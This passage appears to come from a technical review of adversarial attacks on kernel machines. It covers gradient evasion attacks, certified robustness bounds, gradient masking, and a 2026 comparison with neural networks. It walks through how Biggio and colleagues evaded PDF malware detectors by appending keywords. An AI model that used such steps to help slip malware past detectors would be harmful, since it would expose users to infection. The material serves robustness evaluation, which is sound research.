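Other scientists have used the same derivatives to rank inputs. A sensitivity map averages the squared derivative with respect to each input over the data. Squaring prevents positive and negative slopes from cancelling but discards the sign, which an attacker would need. Johnson, Laparra and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel Methods and their derivatives*, apply such maps to satellite data from Europe. One of their models predicts plant productivity at a point from the values around it. Enlarging the neighbourhood from 3 × 3 to 5 × 5 points raised R² only from 0.93 to 0.95 but spread the sensitive areas over much more of the map. Two models that predict about equally well can thus respond to perturbations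 in different places.

Johnson and colleagues also trained an SVM to recognise the region affected by the 2010 drought in Eastern Europe. To obtain a smooth output, they passed its score through tanh, which multiplies the gradient by 1 − tanh²(f(x)). This factor is 1 at the decision boundary and nearly 0 where the score is large in magnitude. The resulting map was brightest near the Caspian Sea, where the two classes overlap. Such a map helps find uncertain decisions, but it makes confident ones look insensitive even where the score itself has a steep slope.

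### The gradient attack of 2013

In the evasion attack that Biggio and colleagues developed from Golland's technique, malicious files have positive scores. The attacker minimizes the score of the modified file x within a distance d_max of the original x⁰, rather than stopping just past the boundary, where a defender could catch the file by adjusting the threshold slightly.

The attack repeats three operations:

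1. Compute the gradient at the current point and scale it to length one.
2. Move a fixed distance t against it.
3. If the new point breaks a constraint, return it to the edge of the allowed region.

The method stops once a step no longer noticeably lowers the objective. It combined repeated gradient steps with projection four years before Mądry and colleagues published their version of PGD. Scaling the gradient to length one avoids steps like the one of 13.4 in the two-point example.

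It does not help when the gradient points the wrong way, as it does at x = −0.5. For this problem, Biggio and colleagues added a term that rewards resemblance to known legitimate files. The attack then minimises

F(x) = f(x) − (λ/n) Σᵢ exp(−d(x, xᵢ)/h),

where the sum runs over n legitimate examples and d is a distance, or a squared distance for a Gaussian-shaped term. The bandwidth h determines how far the influence of each example reaches, and λ determines how much resemblance counts. The sum is an estimate of how densely legitimate files fill the space around x, up to a constant factor.

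In the two-point example, suppose the training point at 2 is the legitimate file. With squared distance, h = 10 and λ = 3, the slope of F at x = −0.5 is 0.769 − 0.803 = −0.034, so the attack now moves right and eventually crosses the boundary. With h = 1, the density term would be almost flat at −0.5, and λ would have to be about 80 to make the slope negative. The density term therefore has to reach further than the classifier's kernel to be useful.

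The density term can lead the attack along a less direct path, so the attacker may need more changes to reach the same score. Biggio and colleagues demonstrated the term's effect by changing a handwritten three until a linear SVM labelled it a seven. The result only weakly resembled a seven without the term, but looked like a mixture of the two digits with it, which is closer to what Golland wanted from an interpretation tool.

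The main test used malicious PDF files. The classifiers' features were counts of about 100 keywords that describe a file's structure, with each count capped at 100. Removing an embedded object can corrupt the file, but the format lets anyone add objects by appending a new version. The attack could therefore only add keywords (x ≥ x⁰ in every entry), and d_max limited the total number added, as measured by the 1-norm.

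This constraint changes the closed-form solution for the 1-norm. If the gradient of the score is (5, −4), an unrestricted attacker would lower the first count, but an attacker who can only add keywords has to raise the second, which to first order lowers the score by 4 per keyword instead of 5. If every gradient entry were positive, no addition would help to first order. Since counts are whole numbers, the attack changes the keyword whose usable gradient entry is largest in absolute value and skips any change that would raise the objective.

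The density term in the experiments used the Manhattan distance, the 1-norm of x − xᵢ, which gives a Laplacian kernel. The gradient printed in the paper contains x − xᵢ where it should have sign(x − xᵢ), and so would give too much influence to keywords whose counts differ greatly between x and xᵢ.

Biggio and colleagues used 500 malicious and 500 legitimate files and averaged over five random splits into training and test sets. They set each classifier's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 0.5% of legitimate files, then measured how many malicious files it missed as the attacker added up to 50 keywords. The results were as follows:

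- The linear SVM missed almost every malicious file after only 5 to 10 additions, however strongly its designers had regularised it. Because a linear model has the same gradient everywhere, the attack kept adding one keyword, usually /Linearized, until it reached the cap.
- SVMs with Gaussian kernels withstood the plain attack better. With γ = 1, the density term made evasion much more likely, so part of their apparent security came from descents that had ended in the wrong place.
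- Neural networks seemed the most robust under the plain attack, but only because their output was so flat that the attack stalled on many files. The density term gave it a direction to follow.

The networks were flat partly because Biggio and colleagues differentiated a probability rather than the raw score it was computed from. Hidden units can also saturate, so switching to the raw score might not have removed the problem entirely.

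The density term made the attack on the linear SVM less successful because it wasted part of the budget. With the plain attack, an attacker who did not know the classifier and trained a substitute on 100 files labelled by the target did only slightly worse than one who knew it. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* reports that the density term did not significantly help the attacker with the substitute against the Gaussian SVM.

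These experiments showed that gradient-based attacks could defeat nonlinear classifiers in a realistic task. They are weaker evidence of which models are more secure, because an attack's success depended so much on its objective. They also covered only 1,000 files and detectors that used only keyword counts. Many of the most useful keywords occur mainly in legitimate files and are easy to add to malicious ones. Biggio and colleagues suggested training classifiers to enclose the legitimate class tightly, so that an attacker would have to imitate legitimate files, which might be impossible without breaking the malware. They expected this to cause more false alarms.

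### A guarantee from the RKHS norm

A failed attack does not show that a model is safe. For kernel models, linearity in feature space provides a guarantee that covers all attacks. The constant b cancels in the change of the score, which leaves

|f(x + η) − f(x)| = |w·(φ(x + η) − φ(x))| ≤ ‖f‖·‖φ(x + η) − φ(x)‖.

The last step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The distance between the two images depends only on the kernel:

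‖φ(x + η) − φ(x)‖² = K(x + η, x + η) − 2K(x + η, x) + K(x, x).

For the linear kernel this is ‖η‖₂², and the bound reduces to the exact formula for linear models. For the Gaussian kernel, K(x, x) = 1 for every input, so

‖φ(x + η) − φ(x)‖² = 2 − 2exp(−γ‖η‖₂²).

With two classes, the label cannot change while the bound on the change stays below |f(x)|. Solving for η gives a certified radius of

√(−ln(1 − f(x)²/(2‖f‖²))/γ)

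in the 2-norm, provided |f(x)| is less than √2‖f‖. If |f(x)| is larger than that, which can happen only when b is not zero, no perturbation of any size can change the label.

The two-point model has ‖f‖² = 2 − 2exp(−4) ≈ 1.96. Its certified radius is 0.35 at x = 0.5 and 0.53 at x = 0. These radii are safely below the true distances of 0.5 and 1, whereas the linear estimates of 0.61 and 13.4 are above them. But a Gaussian model with b = 0 cannot have a certified radius above √(ln 2/γ), or about 0.83/√γ, because its score cannot exceed ‖f‖. Raising γ lowers this limit even if the decision boundary does not move.

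The same method gives a guarantee for the Laplacian kernel, even though that kernel is not differentiable everywhere. The squared distance between the images of x and x + η in feature space is 2 − 2exp(−γ‖η‖₁), so the certified radius is −ln(1 − f(x)²/(2‖f‖²))/γ in the 1-norm. Near the boundary, this radius is much smaller than the Gaussian one, because a function built from Laplacian kernels can change much more abruptly. With γ = 1 and a score of 0.1‖f‖, the Gaussian radius is 0.071 and the Laplacian radius is 0.005.

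Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, obtain the corresponding result for regression. If an attacker could add any vector of length δ to φ(x), the worst squared error would be

(|y − f(x)| + δ‖f‖)²,

which is the formula for linear regression with ‖f‖ in place of the dual norm. This error is at least as large as any that an attacker can cause by changing x, as long as the image of x moves by no more than δ. They use it mainly as a training objective that is easier to minimise than the error under input perturbations.

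Using the result as a guarantee requires translating δ into an input budget. For the Gaussian kernel, the formula for the distance between images gives

‖η‖₂ ≤ √(ln(2/(2 − δ²))/γ).

The paper's table has δ where this formula has δ². For δ = 0.1 and γ = 1, the correct budget is 0.071, but the printed one is 0.23. A perturbation of length 0.23 moves the image in feature space by 0.32, about three times the permitted distance, so the printed budget does not guarantee that the image stays within δ. The rows for the exponential and Laplacian kernels contain the same error.

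### Guarantees from local slopes

The RKHS norm describes the whole function, but an attacker with a small budget can reach only the area around x. Hein and Andriushchenko's theorem divides the score by the steepest slope within a radius R of x and caps the result at R. They prefer local slopes because an ideal robust classifier would be nearly constant over large regions and change sharply between them, and a single global constant would reflect only the sharp changes. In their tests on neural networks with one hidden layer, local slopes gave guarantees up to eight times as large as those from a global bound.

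For the two-point model, a computer can find the steepest local slope directly. With thousands of training points and hundreds of inputs, searching a whole ball for the steepest slope is hard, so Hein and Andriushchenko bound it. For a Gaussian kernel, the squared length of the gradient at a point y is

4γ² Σᵣₛ βᵣβₛ (y − xᵣ)·(y − xₛ) K(xᵣ, y)K(xₛ, y),

where the sum runs over all pairs of training points and βᵣ is the difference between the weights of point r for the two classes. They calculate the largest and smallest values that the inner product and the kernel factors can take within the ball. They then combine these values, pair by pair, so that the total can only be too large.

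| Input x | True distance | Linear estimate | Guarantee from RKHS norm | Guarantee from exact local slope | Guarantee from pairwise bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.32 |
| 0 | 1 | 13.4 | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| −0.5 | 1.5 | 1.01, in the wrong direction | 0.41 | 0.88 | 0.42 |

The exact local slope gives the best guarantee in every row, and its advantage is largest at −0.5, where the steep part of the function is furthest away. The pairwise bound loses much of this advantage, and at 0.5 it does worse than the RKHS norm, because it multiplies maxima that no single y attains together. For x = 0, for example, the term that pairs the training point at 0 with itself multiplies the greatest distance from that point, found at the edge of the interval, by the greatest kernel value, found at the centre.

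Such errors accumulate with more training points. Hein and Andriushchenko trained kernel models on the 60,000 training images of MNIST, which make 3.6 billion ordered pairs. For the model with the standard penalty on the RKHS norm, the average guaranteed radius was 0.058 in the 2-norm, while the perturbations their attack needed to change the label averaged 1.91 in length. The true average distance to a label change lies between these numbers, which differ by a factor of 33. Since an image has 784 pixels, a radius of 0.058 guarantees that the label will stay the same only if every pixel changes by at most 0.002, about half a brightness level.

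The attack needed larger perturbations (3.12 on average) against a second model, trained with a penalty on gradients, but that model had a smaller guarantee (0.045). The two models rank in opposite orders by guarantee and by attack. Hein and Andriushchenko call their kernel bound "not very tight" and attribute this to bounding the sum term by term. The bound is valid for each image, but it is too loose to compare kernel models with each other or with neural networks.

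### Feature-space moves that match no input

The RKHS-norm guarantee is loose for a different reason. It covers every perturbation of a given length in feature space, but an attacker can produce very few of them.

In a Gaussian model with b = 0, the shortest path to the boundary in feature space runs along w and ends at the point φ(x) − f(x)w/‖f‖². The squared length of this point is 1 − f(x)²/‖f‖², which is less than 1 for any input off the boundary. But every real input has an image of length exactly 1, because K(x, x) = 1, so the optimal perturbation in feature space never corresponds to a real input. For the two-point model at x = 0, the end point has length 0.71.

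Golland's formula for irrelevant change measures how much this matters for small steps. With a Gaussian kernel, a tiny step along the gradient moves the image partly along w and partly in directions that leave the score alone. The useful share of the squared movement is

‖∇f(x)‖₂²/(2γ‖f‖²).

In the two-point model, this share is 55% at the boundary, 31% at x = 0.5 and 0.14% at x = 0. The guarantee has to assume 100% along the whole path. Because the share cannot exceed 100%, the formula also limits the slope of any Gaussian model to at most √(2γ)‖f‖. For the two-point model, this limit is 1.98 and the steepest slope is 1.47.

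A small certified radius is therefore weak evidence that a kernel model is fragile. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) found that kernel machines lost accuracy more gradually than neural networks under attack, on both images and tabular data. However, attacks may not reveal a kernel model's true robustness, because with a narrow kernel the gradient can be almost zero at the points where an attack begins.

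## Are kernel models robust, or do their gradients mislead the attacker?

An attack that follows gradients can fail because no perturbation within the budget causes an error, or because the gradients do not lead to the perturbations that do. The second case is called gradient masking. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) studied nine defences for neural networks from one machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking. They broke six of the seven completely and one partially, using attacks that worked around the bad gradients. Masking followed from the design of those defences, but a model with a Gaussian kernel can mask its gradients by accident, because the kernel is nearly flat both at its peak and far from it.

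The two-point model shows the effect once its kernel is narrower. Take

f(x) = exp(−γx²) − exp(−γ(x − 2)²)

with γ = 10 in place of 1. The boundary stays at x = 1. At x = 0 the score is almost exactly 1 and the slope is −1.7 × 10⁻¹⁶, so the linear estimate places the boundary about 6 × 10¹⁵ away, when the true distance is 1. To the left of the training point at 0, the slope again has the wrong sign.

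The boundary is easy to find by another route. The logarithm of the ratio of the two terms is

ln[exp(−γx²) / exp(−γ(x − 2)²)] = γ(x − 2)² − γx² = 4γ(1 − x).

The logarithm is linear in x and positive exactly where f is positive, so it gives the same labels. At x = 0 it equals 40 and has a slope of −40, which puts the boundary at a distance of 40/40 = 1. From x = −0.5 the same calculation gives 60/40 = 1.5, and both distances are exact. The logarithm works because it compares relative changes. At x = 0 the second term is only 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, too small to affect the difference, but its relative growth rate is 40 per unit of x.

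Raising γ from 1 to 10 also lowers the radius that the RKHS norm guarantees at x = 0, from 0.53 to 0.17. The narrow kernel would therefore look safer under a gradient attack but less safe by the guarantee, although the boundary has not moved.

Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of masking:

- One-step attacks succeed more often than iterative ones.
- Attacks without access to gradients succeed more often than attacks with access.
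- Some inputs resist even an attack with no limit on the perturbation.
- Random sampling within the budget finds errors that the gradient attack misses.
- A larger budget does not raise the success rate.

The two-point model with γ = 10 shows several of these signs of gradient masking. From x = −0.5, gradient descent fails at any budget, although one in eight random points within a distance of 2 lies past the boundary. A model that shows none of the signs may still mask its gradients. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object that researchers have come to treat the list of signs as a sufficient test, although it does not describe every case of masking.

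### Gradient attacks on narrow Gaussian kernels

*Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks* (Han and Rubinstein, 2017) measured how the kernel precision γ affects attacks on SVMs with Gaussian kernels, using two handwritten digit datasets, MNIST and USPS, and an email dataset, Spambase. The attack used gradient descent on the score and counted as a success if the label changed within 30 steps.

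The step size moved the most strongly changed pixel by at least five brightness levels in the first step and by more in later ones, so a very short gradient did not stop the attack as long as it pointed the right way. Over 30 steps, these moves add up to more than twice the full brightness range, so the budget hardly constrained the attack either.

The table gives their results for SVMs that distinguish ones from twos in MNIST.

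| γ | Test accuracy | Ones relabelled as twos | Twos relabelled as ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.4% | 100% | 94.1% |
| 0.05 | 99.5% | 100% | 17.0% |
| 0.1 | 99.8% | 90.1% | 11.3% |
| 0.125 | 99.5% | 36.3% | 15.2% |
| 0.5 | 98.6% | 1.5% | 12.9% |

The attack's success rate for ones fell sharply between γ = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, while accuracy hardly changed. Other pairs of digits showed a similar fall at other values of γ. On Spambase, the success rate for legitimate emails fell more gradually, from 61.7% at γ = 0.2 to 9.9% at γ = 100. Against linear SVMs, the same attack succeeded on every digit.

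Han and Rubinstein attribute the failures to the gap between the classes. If the support vectors of opposite classes are further apart than the kernel reaches, an input that leaves its own class enters a region where all kernel values are close to zero, and the gradient no longer leads to the other class. They propose predicting this without running an attack, by counting the support vectors that have a support vector of the opposite class within 2/√γ. For ones and twos, the count fell along with the success rate. It was less reliable on USPS, where 98.3% of the support vectors for the digit one met this criterion at γ = 0.06 but only 8% of the attacks on ones succeeded.

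Han and Rubinstein's second attack shows why the success rates were low. The model gives each of the ten classes a score, and the first attack lowers the highest score, f₁. In a narrow kernel model, the second-highest score, f₂, may fall too, so that it never overtakes f₁. The second attack therefore follows the gradient of f₁/f₂ downhill. When both scores are positive, this gradient has the same direction as the gradient of ln(f₁/f₂), which finds the boundary of the two-point model exactly.

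On ten-class MNIST with γ = 0.5, the quotient attack succeeded on 100% of the images, compared with about 24% for the first attack. It also reached 100% at every other value of γ tested between 0.01 and 10. The absolute pixel changes added up to about 18 per image on average, slightly less than the 19 to 21 that the same attack needed against linear SVMs. These figures give no reason to think that the narrow kernel had moved the boundary further away, although neither is the smallest possible change, and most of the kernel's apparent robustness was due to gradient masking.

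On USPS the quotient attack succeeded on only 71.2% of the images, although this was still better than the first attack's 38.2%. Han and Rubinstein traced the failures to a negative f₂. The downhill direction of the quotient is proportional to

f₁∇f₂ − f₂∇f₁.

This raises the second score and lowers the first if f₂ is positive, but if f₂ is negative, the second term changes sign and the attack raises both scores. This made it hard to turn other digits into a zero on MNIST, because the score for zero was always negative there. Turning the digit into a six first, then into a zero, doubled the success rate.

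The quotient is useless with two classes, because the scores are f and −f and their ratio is always −1. Han and Rubinstein therefore left open how robust their two-class models really were. They presented a well-chosen γ as a way to make SVMs more robust against common attacks, but that holds only while attackers keep using those attacks.

### The comparison with neural networks in 2026

In November 2026 Yadav and colleagues published a much larger study. They trained three types of kernel machine, each with a different loss: kernel ridge regression, which minimises the squared error; kernel SVMs; and kernel logistic regression, which fits class probabilities. Each used a Gaussian or a Laplacian kernel, with the Laplacian based on the ordinary distance ‖x − x′‖₂ instead of the 1-norm. The neural networks were fully connected networks, LeNet-5 and the much larger WideResNet-28-10, plus adversarially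 trained versions of the fully connected networks and LeNet-5.

Most of the tests used Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters) and QMNIST (digits). For each model type, Yadav and colleagues chose the settings with the highest accuracy on unperturbed validation images. They then attacked with 100 steps of PGD and with Auto-PGD, both on the cross-entropy loss, and reported the lower of the two accuracies. They call the second attack AutoAttack, but it is only one of AutoAttack's four parts. Croce and Hein designed the other three partly to catch what this one misses.

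The table shows accuracy under infinity-norm PGD, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Fashion-MNIST, no attack | ε = 8/255 | ε = 20/255 | KMNIST, no attack | ε = 8/255 | ε = 20/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 90.5% | 26.9% | 0.2% | 95.5% | 87.3% | 57.6% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 93.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 98.6% | 95.0% | 30.7% |
| Laplacian kernel ridge | 90.3% | 66.3% | 30.4% | 92.6% | 86.7% | 69.5% |
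| Laplacian kernel logistic | 88.2% | 73.0% | 48.2% | 92.3% | 85.1% | 62.6% |
| Gaussian kernel SVM | 89.6% | 50.7% | 8.3% | 93.1% | 83.0% | 49.5% |

On Fashion-MNIST, all three kernel machines kept far more of their accuracy than the networks did. On KMNIST, however, both networks were still more accurate than all three kernel machines at a budget of 8/255, and the Gaussian SVM was less accurate than LeNet-5 at 20/255. The claim that kernel machines lose accuracy more gradually holds for most of these comparisons, but a user who cares about small perturbations might still prefer a network.

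The most striking result is on KMNIST at a budget of 40/255, which lets every pixel change by up to 16% of the brightness range. Gaussian kernel logistic regression kept 73.4% accuracy without any adversarial training, while an adversarially trained LeNet kept 28.0% and an adversarially trained fully connected network kept 20.1%. However, the test budget was 2.5 times the 16/255 used to train those two networks.

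Robustness on this scale came with lower accuracy on unperturbed images. On Fashion-MNIST, Gaussian kernel logistic regression scored 87.0%, compared with 90.3% for Laplacian kernel ridge regression and 90.5% for LeNet-5. Yadav and colleagues observed a similar shortfall on the other two datasets, including QMNIST, where the Gaussian kernel model scored 97.5% and LeNet-5 scored 98.9%.

The other kernel machines scored far below 73.4% in the same test. Gaussian kernel ridge regression and Laplacian kernel logistic regression each kept 12.5%. The paper gives 16.2% for the Gaussian SVM in its discussion but 3.9% in a later table. Changing either the loss or the kernel removed about 60 percentage points of robust accuracy. Accuracy under PGD doesn't show whether the model that kept 73.4% has its boundary much further from the data or has scores so flat that PGD fails to find adversarial examples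 that exist.

Yadav and colleagues also estimated each image's distance to the boundary, using bisection to find the smallest budget at which Auto-PGD succeeded. On 423 KMNIST images, the median perturbation needed against kernel logistic regression was nearly twice that needed against the adversarially trained networks. On Fashion-MNIST and QMNIST, its median was also higher than that of the adversarially trained fully connected network. These medians show that the advantage does not come from a few unusual images. However, they rely on the same gradients, so they are not independent evidence against masking. On the two-point model at x = −0.5, bisection with a gradient attack would find no successful budget.

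### Harder images, tables and learned features

The advantage was smaller on more complex photographs. For CIFAR-10, Yadav and colleagues tested only five two-class problems, such as aeroplanes against frogs. Kernel machines beat fully connected networks on four of the five, by up to four percentage points. LeNet-5 did about as well as the kernel machines under 2-norm attacks and better under infinity-norm attacks. Yadav and colleagues nevertheless state that kernel machines were consistently more robust than both kinds of network on CIFAR-10, but their detailed results do not support this.

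For tables of records, they used CaFA, an attack that changes entries only in ways that keep a record plausible. It learns from the data which combinations of values do not occur and repairs perturbed records that contain them. At a budget of 0.03, the accuracies after repair were as follows.

| Dataset | Fully connected network | Kernel ridge regression | Recursive Feature Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
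| Phishing websites | 38.1% | 36.8% | 56.4% |
| Bank marketing | 80.8% | 85.6% | 66.2% |
| Adult (income) | 61.3% | 45.4% | 33.7% |

No type of model does best on every dataset, and on the income data the network does much better than the others. These figures cover only the records that CaFA accepts as feasible.

The Recursive Feature Machine in the last column is a kernel machine that learns which input directions matter. It replaces the kernel K(x, z) with K(√M x, √M z), where M is a matrix that starts as the identity. After fitting the model, the algorithm computes the gradient at every training point, averages the outer products of these gradients with themselves to get a new M, and fits the model again. Directions in which the output changes quickly therefore receive more weight in the next round. This can raise accuracy, but a perturbation along those directions also changes √M x more,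 which may be why robustness tends to suffer.

On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, learning M raised the accuracy of a Gaussian kernel machine from 62.6% to 82.5%. The learned version was still more accurate at a perturbation budget of 2/255 (56.6% against 53.9%), but less accurate at 4/255 (36.1% against 46.0%) and 8/255 (21.3% against 34.4%). With a Laplacian kernel, robust accuracy generally fell with each further round of learning. The Gaussian Recursive Feature Machine was still the most robust of the tuned models that Yadav and colleagues compared on SVHN.

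### Narrow and rough kernels

Two kernel settings affected the results as expected if gradients were masked. The first is the length scale σ, which for the Gaussian kernel corresponds to γ = 1/(2σ²). With the Laplacian kernel, shorter length scales generally gave higher robust accuracy under strong attacks but somewhat lower accuracy without an attack. With the Gaussian kernel, the pattern varied more between datasets.

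The second setting is the smoothness of the fitted functions, which the parameter ν determines in the Matérn family of kernels. The Laplacian kernel has ν = 1/2, and the Gaussian kernel is the limit as ν goes to infinity. Robust accuracy under PGD fell as ν rose on KMNIST, QMNIST and SVHN, but there was no clear pattern on Fashion-MNIST.

Yadav and colleagues cite Han and Rubinstein as finding that less smooth kernels are more robust, but don't mention that the quotient attack had defeated such models completely. They also argue that PGD should work well on kernel machines because these have smooth loss surfaces. But a smooth function can still have a gradient too small to be useful. The two-point model with γ = 10 has derivatives of every order, yet its slope at x = 0 is 10⁻¹⁶. The argument also fits poorly with their own result that the roughest kernels appeared the most robust.

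### What a black-box check can detect

To test for masking, Yadav and colleagues used SPSA, short for simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, had turned this old optimisation method into an attack and reduced the accuracy of several published defences to near zero. It needs only the model's outputs. At each step the attacker draws m random vectors Δ whose entries are +1 or −1, and estimates the gradient of the loss J as the average of

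[J(x + αΔ) − J(x − αΔ)] Δ / (2α).

The attack then takes a PGD step along the estimate. If the gradients from the model's formula are misleading, this attack may do better than PGD.

SPSA was a weaker attack than PGD in the tests on kernel machines. On Fashion-MNIST at 8/255, Gaussian kernel logistic regression kept 78.5% accuracy under SPSA and 72.3% under PGD. On KMNIST at 32/255, the Gaussian SVM kept 71.1% under SPSA and 13.7% under PGD. Yadav and colleagues concluded that these models did not mask their gradients. Their table for Gaussian kernel logistic regression covers Fashion-MNIST and QMNIST but not KMNIST, the dataset that the 73.4% figure comes from.

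The test does not support so strong a conclusion. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, explains that gradient-free attacks should almost always do worse than gradient-based ones, so a gradient-free attack that does better is strong evidence of gradient masking. One that does worse is much weaker evidence that masking is absent, because the attack may simply be poor.

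The gradient estimate was probably poor here. Yadav and colleagues averaged it over 16 random vectors, or 32 for kernel logistic regression. Even for a perfectly linear loss with 784 inputs, an estimate from 16 vectors is about 82 degrees from the true gradient, and one from 32 vectors is about 79 degrees from it. PGD would easily beat such an attack on a model with good gradients, and might also beat it on a model with mediocre ones.

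A more basic difficulty is the distance α over which SPSA measures the loss. Yadav and colleagues capped it at 0.001, about a quarter of one brightness level. If the score is flat around x, its values at two points this close together are nearly equal, so the estimate is no more informative than the gradient and can be less so. In the two-point model with γ = 10, the gradient at x = 0 is tiny but has the correct sign, whereas the scores at 0.001 and −0.001 differ by about 3 × 10⁻¹⁹, which double-precision arithmetic rounds to zero.

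With α = 0.5, the two scores differ by 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰. This is still small, but a computer can resolve it, and it has the correct sign. Uesato and colleagues point out that methods like SPSA respond to changes over a finite distance and not only to the slope at one point. However, raising α does not fully solve the problem with hundreds of inputs, because a long random step mostly moves the image away from all training points at once.

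### Masking in Laplacian random features

SPSA did expose one kind of model, the random feature classifier, which approximates a kernel machine without comparing the input with every training point. It multiplies the input x by a matrix W of random numbers, applies a simple function such as a cosine to each result, and feeds these random features to a linear classifier. The kernel determines the distribution of W's entries.

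On KMNIST, a classifier with 50,000 Laplacian random features looked extremely robust under PGD:

| Budget | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under SPSA |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.4% | 89.4% |
| 2/255 | 86.7% | 69.5% |
| 8/255 | 84.6% | 30.1% |
| 20/255 | 81.1% | 8.6% |
| 40/255 | 71.2% | 8.1% |

Under PGD at 40/255, this classifier was almost as accurate as the Gaussian kernel logistic regression on the same dataset, but its true robust accuracy was at most 8.1%. High accuracy under PGD is therefore weak evidence of robustness on its own, even at a perturbation budget where PGD succeeds against most other models.

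Yadav and colleagues trace the problem to the Cauchy distribution that supplies the entries of W for the Laplacian kernel. It produces very large values much more often than a normal distribution does, and a cosine with a very large frequency goes up and down many times within a tiny distance. A function of one input illustrates the consequence:

f(x) = −x + 0.001 sin(10,000x).

The function f(x) = −x + 0.001 sin(10,000x) decreases steadily except for a ripple with a height of 0.001. But its derivative, −1 + 10 cos(10,000x), swings between −11 and 9, and at nearly half of all points its sign is the opposite of the overall trend. A finite difference with α = 0.001 always lies between −1.54 and −0.46, so its sign is always correct.

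The gradients of these random features are thus large and erratic, while those of a narrow Gaussian kernel are close to zero. A finite difference averages out small fluctuations, but it is also close to zero where the function is nearly flat across the whole step. The success of SPSA on Laplacian random features is therefore good evidence that the check detects erratic gradients, but it does not show that the check would have detected vanishing gradients in the kernel machines that passed it.

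### Attacks that could expose a flat score

An attacker who knows a kernel machine's weights can extend the logarithm trick to any pair of classes. The difference between the scores of classes k and l is a weighted sum of kernel values, and the attacker can separate its positive terms, with total P, from its negative ones, with total −N:

f_k(x) − f_l(x) = P(x) − N(x).

A constant in the scores goes into the total that matches its sign. Both totals, P and N, are positive, and ln(P/N) changes sign exactly where the score difference does. Following the gradient of ln(P/N) downhill gives weight to the nearest training points that favour class l, however small their kernel values are. This version avoids the negative scores that made the quotient attack fail on USPS, and it also works with two classes. Neither Han and Rubinstein nor Yadav and colleagues tried it.

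Changing only the loss would not have the same effect. With two classes and a single score f, every loss is a function of f, so its gradient is a multiple of ∇f. Auto-PGD's margin-based objective can prevent the loss from saturating, but it cannot change the direction of a misleading ∇f.

The attacker can also compute scores with the real model but take a more useful gradient from a substitute. Athalye and colleagues developed this method for defences with steps that have no useful derivative. Against a narrow kernel, the attacker could differentiate a model with the same weights and a wider kernel. In the two-point model at x = −0.5, the slope still leads away from the boundary with γ = 1, but with γ = 0.1 it is −0.17 and leads towards the boundary. With many training points, however, a much wider kernel may produce a different boundary.

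Attacks that use only the predicted label do not depend on slopes. In the two-point model, the attacker can start from the training point at 2, which has the other label, and repeatedly halve the interval between it and x = 0. Eleven queries locate the boundary to within 0.001, whether γ is 1 or 10. With many inputs, this search finds a point on the boundary, but usually not the closest one. The Boundary Attack, which the 2019 guide recommends for such tests, then tries random moves along the boundary and keeps those that bring it closer to the original image.

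The drawback of gradient-free attacks is the number of queries they need. In *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019) describe attacks that rely on scores or labels as fairly reliable but slow, and introduce gradient attacks that cope better with masking than earlier ones. Square Attack, the random search in AutoAttack, would also be worth adding because it compares scores after sizeable changes to the image. According to the guide, gradient-free attacks have blind spots too, especially for models with random components, but the kernel machines here have no random components once trained.

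The easiest check is to attack with a very large budget. If every pixel can change by half the brightness range, the attacker can turn all images into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can be right on more than about 10% of the images in ten equally common classes. An attack that leaves accuracy much higher at this budget is missing errors that must exist. Yadav and colleagues stopped at 55/255, where Laplacian kernel logistic regression still had 26.0% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, down from 33.8% at 32/255. This slow decline resembles the fifth warning sign closely enough to justify testing at the larger budget, though it does not prove masking.

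### How far the evidence goes

Uesato and colleagues define a model's obscurity to an attack as the gap between its true worst-case loss and the loss that the attack achieves. Han and Rubinstein showed that this gap was very large for SVMs with narrow Gaussian kernels under simple gradient descent. Their first attack was much weaker than the PGD and Auto-PGD attacks used in 2026, so their result may not hold for those attacks. But it shows that an accurate kernel machine can resist gradient descent and still be no harder to fool than a linear model.

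This doubt applies to some of the newer results more than others. PGD reduced the accuracy of Laplacian kernel ridge regression on Fashion-MNIST to 3.2% at 40/255, so its gradients were useful for nearly all images at some budget. Its 39-percentage-point lead over LeNet-5 at 8/255 may well be partly real. Kernel logistic regression is harder to judge because its accuracy stayed high at budgets where the other models had collapsed. Yadav and colleagues did not run a quotient attack or a label-only attack, so they have shown that many kernel machines are harder to fool with standard gradient attacks, but not that their boundaries are further from the data.

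An earlier study, *Adversarial Examples in Simpler Settings* (Wang, 2021), came to the opposite conclusion, finding that kernel classifiers and neural networks are "non-robust in similar ways". Wang also argued from theory that the most accurate classifier is more likely than not to differ from the most robust one, so anyone who wants robustness should choose a type of model with that in mind or train for it directly.

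Yadav and colleagues reply that Wang tested SVMs with linear and Gaussian kernels, whereas they also used the Laplacian kernel and other losses. They add that a Gaussian kernel is robust if properly tuned. The first point is fair, since their Gaussian SVM was among the weaker kernel machines. The second leaves open whether the tuned kernel is robust, because tuning the length scale can flatten the gradient as well as move the boundary, and an evaluation based on PGD cannot distinguish these effects.

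### Does adding random features help or hurt?

Yadav and colleagues also disagree with a theoretical result about random features. With Gaussian random features, robust accuracy rose steadily as the number of features grew from 10,000 to 60,000. SPSA was weaker than PGD here, so there was no sign of erratic gradients. With enough features, these classifiers were in many cases more robust than fully connected networks and LeNet-5. With Laplacian features trained with the squared error, robust accuracy varied erratically.

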